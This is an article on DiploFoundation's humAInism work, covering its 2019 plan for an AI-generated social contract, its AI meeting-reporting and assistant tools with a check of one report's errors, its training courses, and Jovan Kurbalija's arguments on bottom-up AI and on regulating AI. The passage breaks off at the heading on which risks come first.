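# humAInism: DiploFoundation's project on AI, diplomacy and human-centred governance

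## How humAInism began and what it became

HumAInism is DiploFoundation's name for its work on artificial intelligence (AI). DiploFoundation (Diplo), a non-profit that trains diplomats, first presented humAInism in November 2019 as a single project. Technology companies would feed a large body of human writing into neural networks, which would generate guidelines or a "new social contract" for the digital age. By 2026 the name covered Diplo's research, training, events, software and art about AI. Jovan Kurbalija, the former diplomat who founded Diplo, leads the work.

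### Diplo before humAInism

Diplo began as the Unit for IT and Diplomacy, which Kurbalija set up in 1992 at the Mediterranean Academy of Diplomatic Studies (MEDAC) in Malta, according to a biography on the Serbian website BIDD. The academy had been founded two years earlier under an agreement between Malta and Switzerland, according to MEDAC's *About us* page. In 2002 the same two governments established Diplo as a separate foundation. Its stated mission is to increase the power of small and developing states to influence their own futures. A foreign ministry with a few dozen staff cannot send a specialist to every negotiation on cybersecurity or data, so Diplo teaches its officials, mostly online, and publishes summaries of the meetings they miss. Diplo has more than 7,500 alumni from 208 countries and territories, according to Digital Watch's profile, *DiploFoundation*.

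Kurbalija also heads the Geneva Internet Platform (GIP), a Swiss government initiative that informs and trains diplomats on digital policy. According to DiploFoundation on the Internet Governance Forum's website, two federal offices, for foreign affairs and for communications, established the GIP in 2014, and Diplo operates it. The GIP hosts events in Geneva and runs Digital Watch, a website of news and meeting reports on digital policy. Digital Watch's coverage of humAInism is therefore Diplo's reporting on itself, and the alumni figure above is Diplo's own count. In 2018 and 2019, Kurbalija also jointly headed the secretariat of the United Nations High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which Melinda Gates and Jack Ma chaired. He was still Diplo's executive director in January 2026, according to the announcement of his yearly predictions in the Internet Society's *Diplo 2026 Forecast*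 (2026).

HumAInism first appeared at the 2019 Berlin meeting of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN gathering. The meeting had 3,679 participants from 161 countries and 200 sessions, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2019 Chair’s Summary* (2019). The IGF is multistakeholder, meaning that companies, engineers, academics and campaigners take part alongside officials. Such meetings usually end without a binding text. Anyone with a session slot at the IGF can present an idea without any state's backing, but cannot expect a state to commit to it. Diplomats who work on digital policy also attend multilateral talks, where states negotiate with each other and only governments decide.

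By then, Diplo had already studied AI for the Finnish foreign ministry, which commissioned *Mapping the challenges and opportunities of artificial intelligence for the conduct of diplomacy* from Diplo researcher Katharina Höne and colleagues. More than 150 diplomats, officials, researchers and journalists attended its launch event on 28 January 2019, according to *Event Recap* (Höne and Chivot, 2019). The report distinguishes three ways in which AI affects diplomats. It is a topic they negotiate about, for instance in talks on rules for autonomous weapons. It is a tool they can use, for instance to search a thousand pages of treaty text. It also changes the environment they work in when it shifts wealth or military strength between states, whether or not their ministry uses or discusses AI. A ministry can do well on one of these and badly on another. Buying translation software, for example,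 does not improve its position in talks on AI rules.

### The plan of November 2019

Ten months later Kurbalija proposed using AI to help work out how to govern AI. He presented the idea in a one-hour session in Berlin on 27 November 2019, which Andrej Škrinjarić wrote up in Digital Watch's *HumAInism project* (2019). Kurbalija argued that public debate about AI was stuck between utopia and dystopia. He thought people were right to bring their values to the debate, but that the clash of values then crowded out the actual questions. He proposed bringing AI into the discussion as well.

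The plan had two "pillars". One was the modest idea that AI would help manage the complexity of AI policy, while humans would make the final decisions. Rules that affect AI are scattered across privacy law, trade agreements, technical standards and security doctrine, so software that sorts and compares them would save a small delegation a lot of reading.

The other was the social contract. In the tradition of Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau, a political order is legitimate, and people owe it obedience, because they have consented to it or would consent to it. Diplo wanted to feed AI as much human knowledge as possible and see what contract or set of guidelines it would generate.

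A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers. To train one on text, an algorithm gives it a passage, has it assign a probability to every word that might come next, and then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word more probable. After enough passages, the network can write by repeatedly picking a probable next word and adding it to the text. A large language model is a network of this kind trained on a very large amount of text. In late 2019, the best-known public one was OpenAI's GPT-2. ChatGPT was released three years later.

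Diplo planned to launch the project officially in the first quarter of 2020, with a first stage of about six months. In that stage, technology companies would feed material into the networks and obtain what Škrinjarić called "unique AI-generated formulations". Social scientists would then discuss the results. Kurbalija closed the session by asking everyone in the audience to name, in an online survey, three books to feed into the networks.

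Diplo acknowledged in its plan that relying on books was a problem. Many cultures hold much of their knowledge in speech, which is missing from a network trained only on print. Diplo proposed finding partners who would put oral knowledge into writing. This helps up to a point, but somebody has to decide who speaks for a tradition, and a transcript leaves out the occasion, the speaker and whatever the listeners already knew. A few volumes of transcribed testimony also barely change the probabilities in a network trained on millions of pages of European and American prose, unless the organisers deliberately count those volumes many times over. The organisers have to decide how many times, which is a political choice that an algorithm can't make for them.

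Most of the audience's questions were about how the project would cope with the complexity of existing policies and how objective the choice of material could be. Kurbalija replied that universal objectivity is never achievable, so the project would rely on transparency and explainability. The concession was sensible, but transparency is easier to achieve than explainability. Publishing the book list is simple and would let outsiders see what was missing. Explaining a clause is much harder, because training spreads the effect of each book across the network's numbers, and the list alone doesn't show which books influenced that clause.

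Some people also asked what would happen if the outcome was not the desired one. Kurbalija agreed this was possible but said the process would still be useful, since it would clarify many issues and show what AI could do at the time. This is a fine defence of a workshop but a weak one of an experiment, because no result would count against the idea.

### A reply from within Diplo

Petru Dumitriu, a Romanian diplomat and Diplo senior fellow who had been the Council of Europe's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, responded in July 2020 with a post on Diplo's blog, *Artificial intelligence (AI) and the human condition*. He called the project a wise initiative and thought Geneva, Rousseau's birthplace, was the right place for it, but he doubted that a social contract was the right instrument. He wanted to redefine the human condition first. He argued that people who put AI on a pedestal are consenting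 to hand over some of the functions that make them human, and that they should work out the consequences before drafting the contract's terms.

He had five worries. First, people who no longer need to learn languages, memorise anything or find their own way will become mentally lazy. He had seen someone use GPS to find the toilets in an airport. Second, society may split into a minority who code and a majority who depend on them. Third, fire, dynamite, atomic energy, aeroplanes and drones all began with good intentions and later killed people, so people should study a technology's dangers before advertising its benefits. Fourth, unelected powers enabled by technology may bring a new totalitarianism. Fifth, algorithms may take the place of God.

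The last worry is the least convincing, since Dumitriu himself observes that religion has survived every previous advance in science and gives little reason why this one should differ. The worry about coders applies most directly to the project. If coders write smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically), he remarked, "we may not need philosophers to write social contracts". The project was meant to tie technology more closely to society's needs, but Diplo's plan put technology companies in charge of producing the first draft and brought in the social scientists afterwards.

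### What a generated contract could show

It was already practical to train a network to write in a chosen style. In June 2019 Bullock and Luengo-Oroz (2019), in *Automated Speech Generation from UN General Assembly Statements*, described taking a language model already trained on other text and fine-tuning it, or training it further, on a smaller collection of General Assembly speeches. The model then generated remarks in the style of political leaders. They meant the exercise as a warning, because it was so easy to do.

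Diplo would almost certainly have needed the same method. A hundred people naming three books each yields at most three hundred titles, far too little text to train a network in a language from scratch. The contract would therefore have mixed material from the chosen books with material from the base model's earlier training data, and a reader could not have told which was which. A single generated text would have been weak evidence of what "human knowledge" recommends, because it would have depended on the chosen books, the base model, the opening prompt and chance.

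The exercise could have taught a good lesson about bias if Diplo had fine-tuned the same model on several different libraries, such as one of European philosophy, one of Chinese classics and one of transcribed oral testimony, and generated many contracts from each. Clauses that appeared with every library would suggest the influence of the base model or the prompt, while clauses that varied with the library would show, in a form any diplomat could grasp, how much the result depends on the choice of data. Even then, the results would hardly have amounted to a social contract. Nothing in Škrinjarić's account suggests that Diplo planned such comparisons.

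### What authority it could have

Legitimacy is a separate matter from evidence. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff assess the governance of AI against five theorists, from Hobbes to Nozick, using three types of consent (explicit, tacit and hypothetical) and three forms of legitimacy (procedural, moral-substantive and recognitional) as benchmarks. They write about AI's growing role in public governance, but the benchmarks fit Diplo's proposal well.

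There was no explicit consent, because the people in Berlin were to choose books and nobody asked them to accept terms. Tacit consent comes from living under an arrangement and going along with it, and no one would have been living under this one. Hypothetical consent is the most promising basis, since a defender could argue that a text distilled from the widest possible library approximates what reasonable people everywhere would accept. But how often an idea appears in print depends on who could write, publish and be translated, and a probable next sentence is not a reason to agree to anything. John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, whereas the writers in any library knew theirs.

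The plan's results on legitimacy are more mixed. It does poorly on procedure because the organisers and their partner companies control every step that shapes the text. It deserves some credit on recognition, meaning whether the people affected count as parties with standing, for its effort to include oral traditions. A generated text might do very well on substance, since a clause can be just regardless of who or what produced it, and readers can judge the text line by line. But a text that succeeds only on substance has the authority of a good pamphlet, and people would still have to be persuaded to accept it.

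None of this rules out having a machine write the draft. Small committees have drafted many constitutions, which drew their authority from the debates in assemblies that followed and from adoption by voters or legislatures. *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI* also emphasises the public's role, calling for people to renew the terms of the social contract by taking part in choices about AI. Diplo planned for social scientists to discuss the machine's draft, but not for anyone to adopt it. That is enough if the text was only meant to start an argument, but the phrase "new social contract" implies more than that.

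By contrast, AI World Society's *Social Contract for the AI Age*, dated 9 September 2020, has human signatories, including Michael Dukakis, the former governor of Massachusetts; Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga, a former president of Latvia; and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. They had no public mandate either, but a critic can ask a signatory what a clause means and why it is there, and the signatory can defend it, amend it or withdraw.

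### From one experiment to an umbrella

It is unclear whether Diplo ever ran the experiment. According to the timetable given in Berlin, the first stage should have ended between summer and early autumn 2020. That July, Dumitriu still described the contract as something the project "would" find a way towards. Two months later, Höne discussed machine-written diplomatic texts at length in *GPT-3 for diplomacy?* but mentioned no generated contract, although it would have been the obvious example. Digital Watch's later profile of Diplo does not mention one either, and no public trace of the contract has turned up. Diplo may have dropped the experiment, or run it without giving the result much publicity.

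Höne described one product of humAInism, a Speech Generator for diplomats who work on digital policy and cybersecurity. The user selects an opinion on each of several topics, and a chain of small algorithms builds a speech from those choices. One algorithm finds key phrases, another recommends paragraphs on the topic, and another summarises them. Jovan Njegic, the developer, wanted to imitate how a person reasons while writing a speech. A user who dislikes the result can go back and adjust a step. Höne called the generator an illustration rather than a finished application.

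The design also reflected doubts about large language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in a test version that June, predicted the next word very well but, in Höne's view, had no grasp of the text as a whole. She suspected that diplomacy would need more specialised systems, though she acknowledged that Diplo had not been able to test GPT-3. General-purpose models have since improved far more than she expected, and Diplo now builds assistants on other companies' models.

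The name meanwhile came to refer to more than the experiment. At the 2023 IGF, Kurbalija argued for AI that communities build from the bottom up. Digital Watch's report, *Bottom-up AI and the Right to be Humanly Imperfect*, directed readers to a general Diplo page titled "Humanism in AI (humAInism)". A Diplo blog post, which the trade portal eTrade for all republished, refers to "human-centric AI, or humAInism, as we call it at Diplo". In its profile of Diplo, Digital Watch calls humAInism a "banner" for blog posts, policy briefs and reports on governance, diplomacy, technology, philosophy, linguistics and the arts. In 2026, Digital Watch's *2027 Geneva AI Summit* described it as "Diplo’s holistic approach to AI", which includes research, training, events, software development and the arts, and is based on the belief that humans should remain at the core of AI's use and progress.

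The meaning of humAInism changed a great deal in six years. The 2019 project was meant to produce a social contract by the autumn of 2020, when anyone could have asked to read it. The name now stands for a belief that humans should stay at the core, which has no deadline and which few people would dispute. There is little to test in that belief, but the work Diplo does under the name can be tested. The 2026 description does not mention a social contract, but the more modest half of the Berlin plan, using AI to help people who face more policy than they can read, survives in software that Diplo uses at real meetings.

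## How Diplo's AI tools and training work

Diplo mainly uses its AI to report on meetings. The IGF can run ten sessions at once, and for years Diplo sent people to take notes and write the reports by hand. Andrijana Gavrilović, who used to do this work, said in a session at the IGF (2024) that a meeting of an hour and a half took another two hours to write up. By the third report of the day, she said, the writer was producing sentences that made little sense, and when an editor asked what one of them meant, the writer sometimes couldn't remember. With AI, Diplo can publish about 50 reports a day.

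### From recording to report

Diplo first records the session, and speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript in 20 to 30 minutes. Gavrilović considers these transcripts more complete than the IGF's live captions, because a human captioner can't type every word a fast speaker says. Staff then mark where each speaker starts and stops. This is tedious, but without it the AI would have no record of who made each claim in 30 pages of text.

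A large language model condenses the transcript into a report of about 1,000 words. It also lists each speaker's arguments and supporting evidence, along with agreements, disagreements, thought-provoking comments and follow-up questions. Kurbalija told the same audience that the speakers haven't negotiated these agreements, and that the model has only found something their statements have in common. Two ambassadors who both praise an inclusive internet can still vote against each other.

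The system then produces a knowledge graph, a diagram in which dots stand for people and topics and lines show who spoke about what. Diplo merges the graphs from each day's sessions, and at the end those from the whole forum. A participant interested in AI in indigenous languages can then find and meet someone who raised the topic in another session. In 2023, after Diplo had processed a batch of UN speeches, Kurbalija told the IGF that Bangladesh and Slovakia had turned out to be close on climate change and digital issues.

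People still do part of the writing. Each morning during the IGF, Diplo sends out a summary that labels which parts are human and which are artificial, and its staff choose the interesting points to include. For the UN General Assembly's general debate in 2023, the contents list in Diplo's *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* shows that DiploAI, Diplo's in-house system, generated the first version of the coverage of AI and digital issues. Diplo's experts then refined and added to this coverage, which was on the subject they know best. AI alone provided the overall report on the debate.

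Switzerland piloted the system at the UN Security Council while serving as an elected member. The pilot covered ten meetings, according to *A Plus for Peace*, and each report contained a transcript, a knowledge graph, reports by speaker and by theme, and a set of questions and answers based on the UN's policy paper *A New Agenda for Peace*. Diplo also covered Council sessions on scientific development and on women, peace and security, again with Swiss support, according to its *Just-in-time reporting from the UN Security Council*.

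### Answers that point to speeches

Readers can also ask an AI assistant questions. Diplo built one for the IGF and another for the General Assembly's 2024 debate, the eighth in a row it had covered (Diplo, 2024). In Kurbalija's 2023 demonstration, he asked how governments should combine action on climate change with action on gender, and the system composed an answer from speeches that heads of state had just given. The system can also show the speech passages an answer came from.

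The main technique is retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks a question, the system searches its documents for relevant paragraphs and sends them, along with the question, to a large language model, which writes an answer based on them. Unlike fine-tuning, this does not change the model. The system also keeps a list of the paragraphs it sent, so it can show them next to the answer. Kurbalija insists on showing these sources partly out of fairness, since he thinks people whose remarks appear in an AI's answer deserve credit.

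In 2024 Diplo was using about a dozen language models, some run in-house and others provided by companies such as OpenAI and Google. Later in the same session, Kurbalija said that everything Diplo does is based on open source. That can't be quite right, because OpenAI's main models and Google's Gemini are not open source, but it may be true of the software Diplo has built around them.

An audience member asked about hallucination, in which a model generates false statements as fluently as true ones. Kurbalija replied that some hallucination is unavoidable in a system based on probability, but that retrieval, knowledge graphs and annotated documents had cut it to a minimal level. With knowledge graphs, he said, it was "almost impossible". He gave no figures and asked people to report any cases they noticed. Retrieval does help, because a model given the right paragraph is less likely to make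 something up. But the model can still misread the paragraph, and a knowledge graph is only as accurate as the transcript and links used to build it.

### Checking one report

Diplo prints the transcript beneath each AI-generated report, so anyone can compare the two. Diplo's *Predictions* (2026), the page for a webinar Kurbalija gave on 8 January 2026, should be an easy case because the webinar had only two speakers, Kurbalija and the moderator, Su Sonia, and both work for Diplo.

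Some of the errors are small. Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, appears in the transcript as "Cloudy" (twice), "Cloud" and "Anthropic Cloud", and ChatGPT appears as "ChargPT". In the session report, the model corrected "ChargPT" at first, but the error reappears further down, in the analysis by speaker. The model also kept "Anthropic Cloud", which is more misleading because it sounds like a real product. Speech recognition often gets names wrong. For example, the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists the Estonian diplomat Rein Tammsaar as a speaker at a press event, but his name appears as "Reine Tamsar" in the UN's automatic transcript.

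A more serious error in the session report is a false quotation. Late in the webinar, Kurbalija remarked that students now use ChatGPT to write their essays and no longer develop critical thinking. The report attributes this concern to Su Sonia, in quotation marks, in words that neither of them used. The analysis by speaker lists it among her arguments, with Kurbalija's sentences as the evidence, and then counts it as a point on which the two agree. Su Sonia did share the worry, but the report cites the wrong evidence for it. A little later, she suggested that AI might not need to become superintelligent if people become dumb enough by handing their thinking over to it. The report also lists points of "unexpected consensus", two of which have Kurbalija as their only speaker.

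The AI attributed one remark more accurately than the transcript did. The transcript runs a question from Su Sonia into Kurbalija's previous answer, so he seems to ask himself what he foresees for the economy. The AI's list of thought-provoking comments includes her remark from that passage under her own name.

According to the transcript, Kurbalija also said that the market value of Nvidia, the American chip company, exceeds the combined GDP of Africa and is "something like 4.6 billion". He must have meant trillion, and either he misspoke or the software transcribed him incorrectly. The figure of 4.6 billion appears again in the analysis by speaker.

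Pointing readers to the source helps with some of these errors. Anyone who looks up the essay remark in the transcript will find the real speaker within a minute. It doesn't help with "Cloudy", because the mistake is already in the transcript and only the recording would settle it. With Nvidia it makes things worse, because the source appears to confirm the wrong number. A link also can't lead readers to something the model left out. This may be the most serious kind of error for a diplomat, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the one in which a government changed its position.

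Diplo warns at the foot of the page that DiploAI's reports are not official records, may contain errors and may misspell names. One page isn't enough to tell how common such errors are, and no independent measurement of the system's accuracy or outside count of its users has turned up. The best outside testimony comes from Eugênio Garcia of Brazil's foreign ministry, who as a young diplomat had to sit in the General Assembly and summarise speeches for his capital. At the 2024 session he called the tool a public service and invited Diplo to teach young Brazilian diplomats, which is good evidence of demand but not of how accurate the reports are. To measure accuracy, Diplo could ask outsiders to check a few hundred randomly chosen claims against the recordings and note anything important the reports had missed.

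### What a diplomatic report is for

How much these errors matter depends on the kind of report. Diplo held an online debate on the subject with more than 200 participants. Höne (2023) summarised it by hand in *Will AI take over diplomatic reporting*, and DiploAI produced its own summary. Liz Galvez, a former British diplomat who teaches for Diplo, distinguished factual from analytical reporting. A report on the General Assembly's general debate is factual. It records who said what for the ministry, the speeches are repetitive, and governments usually signal anything new in advance. Galvez was happy to let AI do much of this work. An analytical report explains what an event means for the diplomat's own country and what should happen next. It draws on trusted contacts and off-the-record conversations, and she could not imagine AI ever producing one.

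Umej Bhatia, Singapore's ambassador in Geneva, broadly agreed. He thought AI could save small missions a lot of time by recording, transcribing and summarising multilateral meetings, where states mostly restate known positions. But he wanted a diplomat to check each summary for mistranslations, double meanings and the implications of particular phrases. He also warned that AI text "can mimic authority without any substance".

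Galvez's stronger reason for her confidence is that AI can't report a conversation it has no record of. That will stay true however good the models become, although a diplomat could dictate notes into a private system. Her weaker reason, that AI lacks political judgement, assumed that the technology would remain limited, and models have improved a great deal since 2023. The two kinds of report are also harder to separate than they seem, because when a debate is almost all repetition, the valuable part of a factual report is the rare departure from usual positions, and recognising one takes some judgement.

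Silence is even harder for AI to interpret. At the 2024 IGF session, the questioner who had asked about hallucination, a former member of an EU delegation, pointed out that diplomats sometimes send a message by saying nothing. Kurbalija conceded that AI works only from what people put into it. He said Diplo was "faking it" by presuming that someone who doesn't object is content, which he admitted was tricky. The presumption is correct by definition under a formal silence procedure, where a text is adopted unless somebody objects before a deadline. Elsewhere it will often be wrong, because a government that disagrees may keep quiet to avoid a row.

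In 2025 Diplo also asked whether the UN should be writing so many reports. Diplo's *Global call grows for limits on risky AI uses* gives both sides. Critics argue that reports can't prevent wars or build trust without political will, and that their drafters often care more about avoiding offence than about telling the truth. Defenders reply that reports give states a shared baseline of facts and room for informal diplomacy before formal talks begin. Kurbalija believes that AI can increasingly supply the facts and summaries but that human insight is still needed. Diplo's *UN reports at a crossroads* concludes that reports should clarify choices without replacing negotiation.

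If the defenders are right in their second point, that officials build trust while they argue over a draft, a machine that delivers the finished text in ten minutes saves them time but takes away a chance to build that trust. Text that is easy to generate can also overwhelm the people who have to read it. In the January 2026 webinar, Kurbalija described a 120-page policy report on AI from an organisation he declined to name, whose staff had forgotten to delete their prompts to the AI. He complained that a diplomat would still have to read it in case page 56 contained something dangerous for their country.

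### Comments as data

Diplo's reporting system relies on language models that anyone can rent. Diplo thinks it can add a large store of comments by people who know the subject. It has taught its courses through annotation for two decades. A student or lecturer highlights a passage in a text and comments on it, and others reply. In 2023 Diplo counted 20,041 annotations in 16 courses, which drew 8,405 replies and comments. Kurbalija put the total at half a million in 2024 and estimated that a big company starting from nothing would need three to five years to catch up.

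AI companies pay people to label data, often in poorer countries. Kurbalija argues that almost anyone can label a picture of a cat, but only someone with experience of negotiations can explain what a silence procedure means in a particular text. Suppose he highlights a paragraph about the Middle East and asks his colleague Sorina Teleanu what she thinks of the argument, and she answers. The system now has the paragraph, their exchange about it, and a sign that two specialists found it important. When a later question touches on the same subject, the system can retrieve all of this along with the original text. Staff produce the data while teaching and doing research, so Diplo doesn't have to pay for labelling separately. It can also keep the results in-house, which matters a good deal to Kurbalija.

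This is a sensible way to build a specialised assistant, but in the half-million total, a student's passing remark counts as much as an ambassador's explanation. The total also doesn't show whether the comments improve the assistant's answers. Diplo could test this by giving the assistant the same questions with and without the comments and asking diplomats to grade the answers blind, but it doesn't seem to have published such a test. Kurbalija said the biggest hurdle was human. Diplo's staff are used to reading a text for their own purposes, and he wants them to keep their colleagues' interests in mind as they read and comment.

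In March 2024, Diplo held a two-day dialogue in Geneva on the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital cooperation that UN members were then negotiating. According to Diplo's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), DiploAI generated two drafts of a compact from the rapporteurs' notes, the participants' exchanges with an AI assistant and a few hundred annotated documents, and experts then corrected the major hallucinations. These drafts are probably the closest Diplo has publicly come to the machine-written social contract it proposed in 2019.

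The longer draft, of about 2,700 words, is fluent but padded. It has two almost identical principles on cultural sensitivity and another two on inclusive participation. It also twice commits its signatories to fostering "bottom-up AI", which is Kurbalija's term. The participants may have asked for that, or it may have come from the background documents. Readers can't tell, because the published drafts lack the source links that Diplo insists on for its assistants.

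### Learning by negotiating and building

The same page has a third compact, which students wrote with some help from AI at a summer school in Driebergen, in the Netherlands, from 8 to 19 August 2023. Teleanu, who taught the course, told the 2023 IGF that there were 25 students in five teams, but the written account has 22 students in eight delegations, including China, Brazil, the African Union and civil society. Most of the students were new to digital governance. Diplo gave each team its own AI adviser, built on digital policy documents and submissions from governments and other groups to the real negotiations.

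At the end, Teleanu asked the students what they thought of the advisers. The students said they had used them to polish their language, prepare their arguments and learn about the country or group they represented. They had also learned that the advisers sometimes hallucinate, so they had to think answers through for themselves. Diplo had hoped for this lesson, as Teleanu and Kurbalija both oppose banning AI from schools and think students should discover its faults by using it. However, this account comes only from Teleanu, and the students may have been reluctant to criticise their lecturer's software.

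Their compact is livelier than the machine's drafts. The students started from a policy brief by the UN Secretary-General, amended it and added a lot. They proposed turning the IGF into a "Digital Cooperation Forum", spending at least a tenth of development aid on digital transformation, and honouring those who keep their pledges with an annual prize called the Golden Router, a trophy made of recycled electronic waste. It's hard to say how much the advisers contributed, since no group of students negotiated without one.

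Diplo offers working professionals the AI Apprenticeship, an online course in which each participant builds an AI assistant on a subject of their choice. The name comes from the Swiss system of vocational training. The version described in Diplo's *AI Apprenticeship online course* (2025) lasted eight weeks, took four to six hours a week and cost €990, with partial scholarships for people from developing countries. Weeks of theory alternated with weeks of practice. Participants collected a set of documents, wrote and refined the prompts that tell a chatbot how to behave, reviewed its answers and adjusted the chatbot in response to users' comments. The idea is that people learn the importance of data better by swapping one document for another and watching an answer change than by hearing a lecture about it.

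A later syllabus, in Diplo's *AI Apprenticeship online course*, has four modules instead of three, with more time on retrieval. It includes "chunking", or cutting documents into passages short enough for the system to search. A cut in the wrong place can separate a rule from its exception, and the assistant may then quote the rule alone.

The course had 40 participants between October and December 2024, according to Kurbalija's *How to train diplomats for the AI era*. Diplo ran it three more times in 2025, including once for international organisations based in Geneva, according to its *AI apprenticeships and short courses advance online learning*. The course page quotes satisfied graduates from the Swiss foreign ministry, the World Health Organization and the West African bloc ECOWAS. Diplo chose the quotations, which are mostly about gaining confidence and planning to build things. It would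 be more useful to know how many of the assistants were still in use six months later. Kurbalija said in the January webinar that participants make their first AI agent in five minutes, but that a good one takes at least two months, which is about as long as the course.

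## What Kurbalija argues about governing AI, and how it holds up

Diplo teaches officials to build their own AI assistants partly because Kurbalija thinks it matters who holds an institution's knowledge. He wants people, communities and institutions to build and control AI based on their own knowledge, as an alternative to the systems of a few large companies. He calls this "bottom-up AI". His views on regulation and risk reflect the same worry about power.

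### The case for bottom-up AI

Al Jazeera published his fullest statement of the idea in June 2023. Kurbalija, in *The case for bottom-up AI*, observed that people reveal how they think through the questions they put to a chatbot, and that companies can extract patterns from those questions and make money from them. With the points he has added since, the argument goes like this:

1. AI companies capture people's knowledge, which matters more than raw data.
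2. Whoever holds that knowledge gains power over the people it came from.
3. Open models and a modest amount of good local data are enough to build useful AI.
4. So communities should build their own AI, keep their knowledge in it and decide for themselves what to share.

In Diplo's January 2026 webinar, Kurbalija called data "just ingredients". His example was an AI tool that summarises a Zoom call and so captures the insights people reached in it. The distinction between data and knowledge is useful. A list of who attended a negotiation is data, while an explanation of why one delegation gave way on paragraph 12 is knowledge. Privacy law may protect the list but not the explanation, because the explanation need not contain personal details.

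In the 2023 article, Kurbalija called the danger "knowledge slavery", in which corporate or government monopolies control people's access to their own knowledge. By 2026 he was warning of "techno-slavery", arguing that feudal peasants at least had some agency. "Slavery" is too strong a word, and the argument skips a step. Copying knowledge doesn't take it away from anyone, and a ministry that pastes its files into a chatbot still has them. The loss comes later, if staff stop keeping their own records and can reach past work only through the company's system. He makes a better version of the argument when he compares AI with social media. An institution can't leave a platform if its data and knowledge graph work only there. He therefore wants common standards, so that people who can't build their own AI can at least switch between other people's.

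The article relied on a leaked Google document to argue that bottom-up AI was feasible. According to the document, open-source developers were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The data would come from experts commenting on texts as they work, as Diplo's staff do. At the 2023 IGF, however, Kurbalija admitted he was nervous about how much hardware it takes to train big models. If hardware decided the matter, he said, you could forget the garage and bottom-up AI. He also noted that one of the best open models, Llama, came from Meta, and joked that he had never expected Mark Zuckerberg to become one of his heroes. Relying on Meta is a real weakness in the bottom-up approach, because communities that adapt its models have no say in whether it releases the next one.

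He also had a cultural reason. As in the 2019 plan, he wanted people to put unwritten traditions into writing, this time African thinking about the individual and the community, so that AI wouldn't draw only on European philosophy.

Kurbalija claims too much for local ownership. He wrote that it would protect privacy and intellectual property, and would even make fears for humanity's survival less prominent. The privacy claim is sound, since a model on a ministry's own server needn't send any data out. The survival claim doesn't follow, because people who fear extinction fear the most capable systems, and a ministry's small model doesn't limit what a large company trains.

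### The right to be humanly imperfect

Kurbalija also wants to protect people from having to compete with machines on efficiency. In *Demystifying AI* (Kurbalija, 2024), the slides for a talk in Geneva, he proposed a right to be humanly imperfect "even when it is not economically optimal and efficient", with examples such as the right to remain "natural", to disconnect, to be anonymous, and to be employed over machines. In January 2026 he complained that the human rights community was repeating its speeches on bias and ethics from three or four years earlier while neglecting the rights that protect people's knowledge, education and dignity.

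The right Kurbalija defines would still hold if machines were better than humans at everything. This is a considerable strength, because many defences of human work depend on a shrinking list of things that AI can't do.

The difficulty is in deciding what each right would require of other people. The right to disconnect is clear, because the employer has to stop sending messages after hours. A right to be employed over machines would oblige someone to hire the slower candidate, and Kurbalija's slides don't say who would bear the cost. A worker's imperfections can also affect others. A novelist who refuses AI harms nobody, but a patient might reasonably object to a radiologist who claims a right to make mistakes in detecting tumours. The idea works best as a limit on how employers and governments may measure people. A general right to a job would also have to specify who pays for it.

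### What exactly to regulate

Kurbalija finds much of the debate about regulating AI too vague to be useful, and asks which part of AI a rule is meant to govern. The 2024 slides set out a pyramid with four layers. Hardware is at the bottom, governed by export controls, sanctions, trade rules and standards. Above it are data, governed by privacy law and rules on business data; algorithms, governed by technical standards and compliance checks; and applications, governed by consumer protection and competition law.

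Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. Export controls affect which chips run the model, and privacy law limits which customer records the bank can feed into it. A technical standard might prescribe how to test it, and consumer law might let a rejected customer complain. Different officials handle each of these issues, often in different international organisations, so a small foreign ministry needs to know which issue it is dealing with. Lawfare published a similar framework, also adapted from internet governance, that includes the materials and energy the hardware depends on.

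In Diplo's forecast webinar of January 2025, Kurbalija argued for regulating the uses of AI rather than its algorithms. His pyramid labels the algorithm layer "AI capabilities", so he was also arguing against rules for what models might one day be able to do. A harmful use has a victim, a culprit and usually a court that can hear the case, none of which exist for a future capability. At the 2023 IGF he was suspicious of arguments based on the future in general, because people have so often been told in the name of an ideology to forget today and wait for a bright tomorrow.

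The Living Library's *It's just distributed computing*, an outside paper, gives him some support. According to its abstract, governing AI capabilities would require control of data, computing power, networks and software all at once, which amounts to "total control of distributed computing". That would be a good reason not to attempt the most ambitious kind of regulation, but a government can require a company to test a model before release, or to report accidents, without controlling every network. Capabilities also needn't be vague, since an evaluator can set a model a fixed task and count how often it succeeds. And a rule about uses comes too late if the harm happens while a company is still developing the model.

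### Whether existing law is enough

Kurbalija's preference for regulating uses fits Diplo's view that most of the necessary law already exists. Diplo's *AI Summit in Geneva*, written after the Delhi summit of February 2026, argues that rules on intellectual property, data, human rights, trade and warfare already cover many of AI's effects, but that the political will to apply them is often missing. Diplo would amend these rules where needed and seldom draft new ones. Its practical test is whether a citizen, company or country with an AI problem has someone to call who will answer.

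Existing law does rather badly by that test. In the January 2026 webinar, Kurbalija described a man in Serbia who had built his business on a YouTube channel, which YouTube then removed. The company ignored him and his government couldn't help. Kurbalija thought only the American and Chinese governments could have done anything. Many laws apply to such a case, but Serbian officials have little power to enforce them against a company in California.

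Kurbalija's position on monopolies has also changed. In the Al Jazeera article, he wrote that current legal, policy and market mechanisms "cannot deal with" the risk of knowledge monopolies. Five months later, in *How can we deal with AI risks?*, he said that competition law, data protection and intellectual property could help if people decided to act. The second view is more reasonable, but it leaves open whether any competition authority outside the largest markets could enforce a ruling.

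Weapons are another case where existing law may not be enough. At Diplo's forecast event in January 2024, audience members said that talks on military AI were far from consensus and that some people considered existing humanitarian law insufficient for autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *AI and Digital Predictions for 2024 report* (2024). *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Geneva Graduate Institute, describes existing governance mechanisms as slow, fragmented and held back by geopolitical competition, private interests and low trust. Diplo could reply that this is just the lack of political will it complains about. But if states need a new agreement before anyone can enforce the old rules across borders, applying existing law requires a fair amount of new law.

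### Which risks come first

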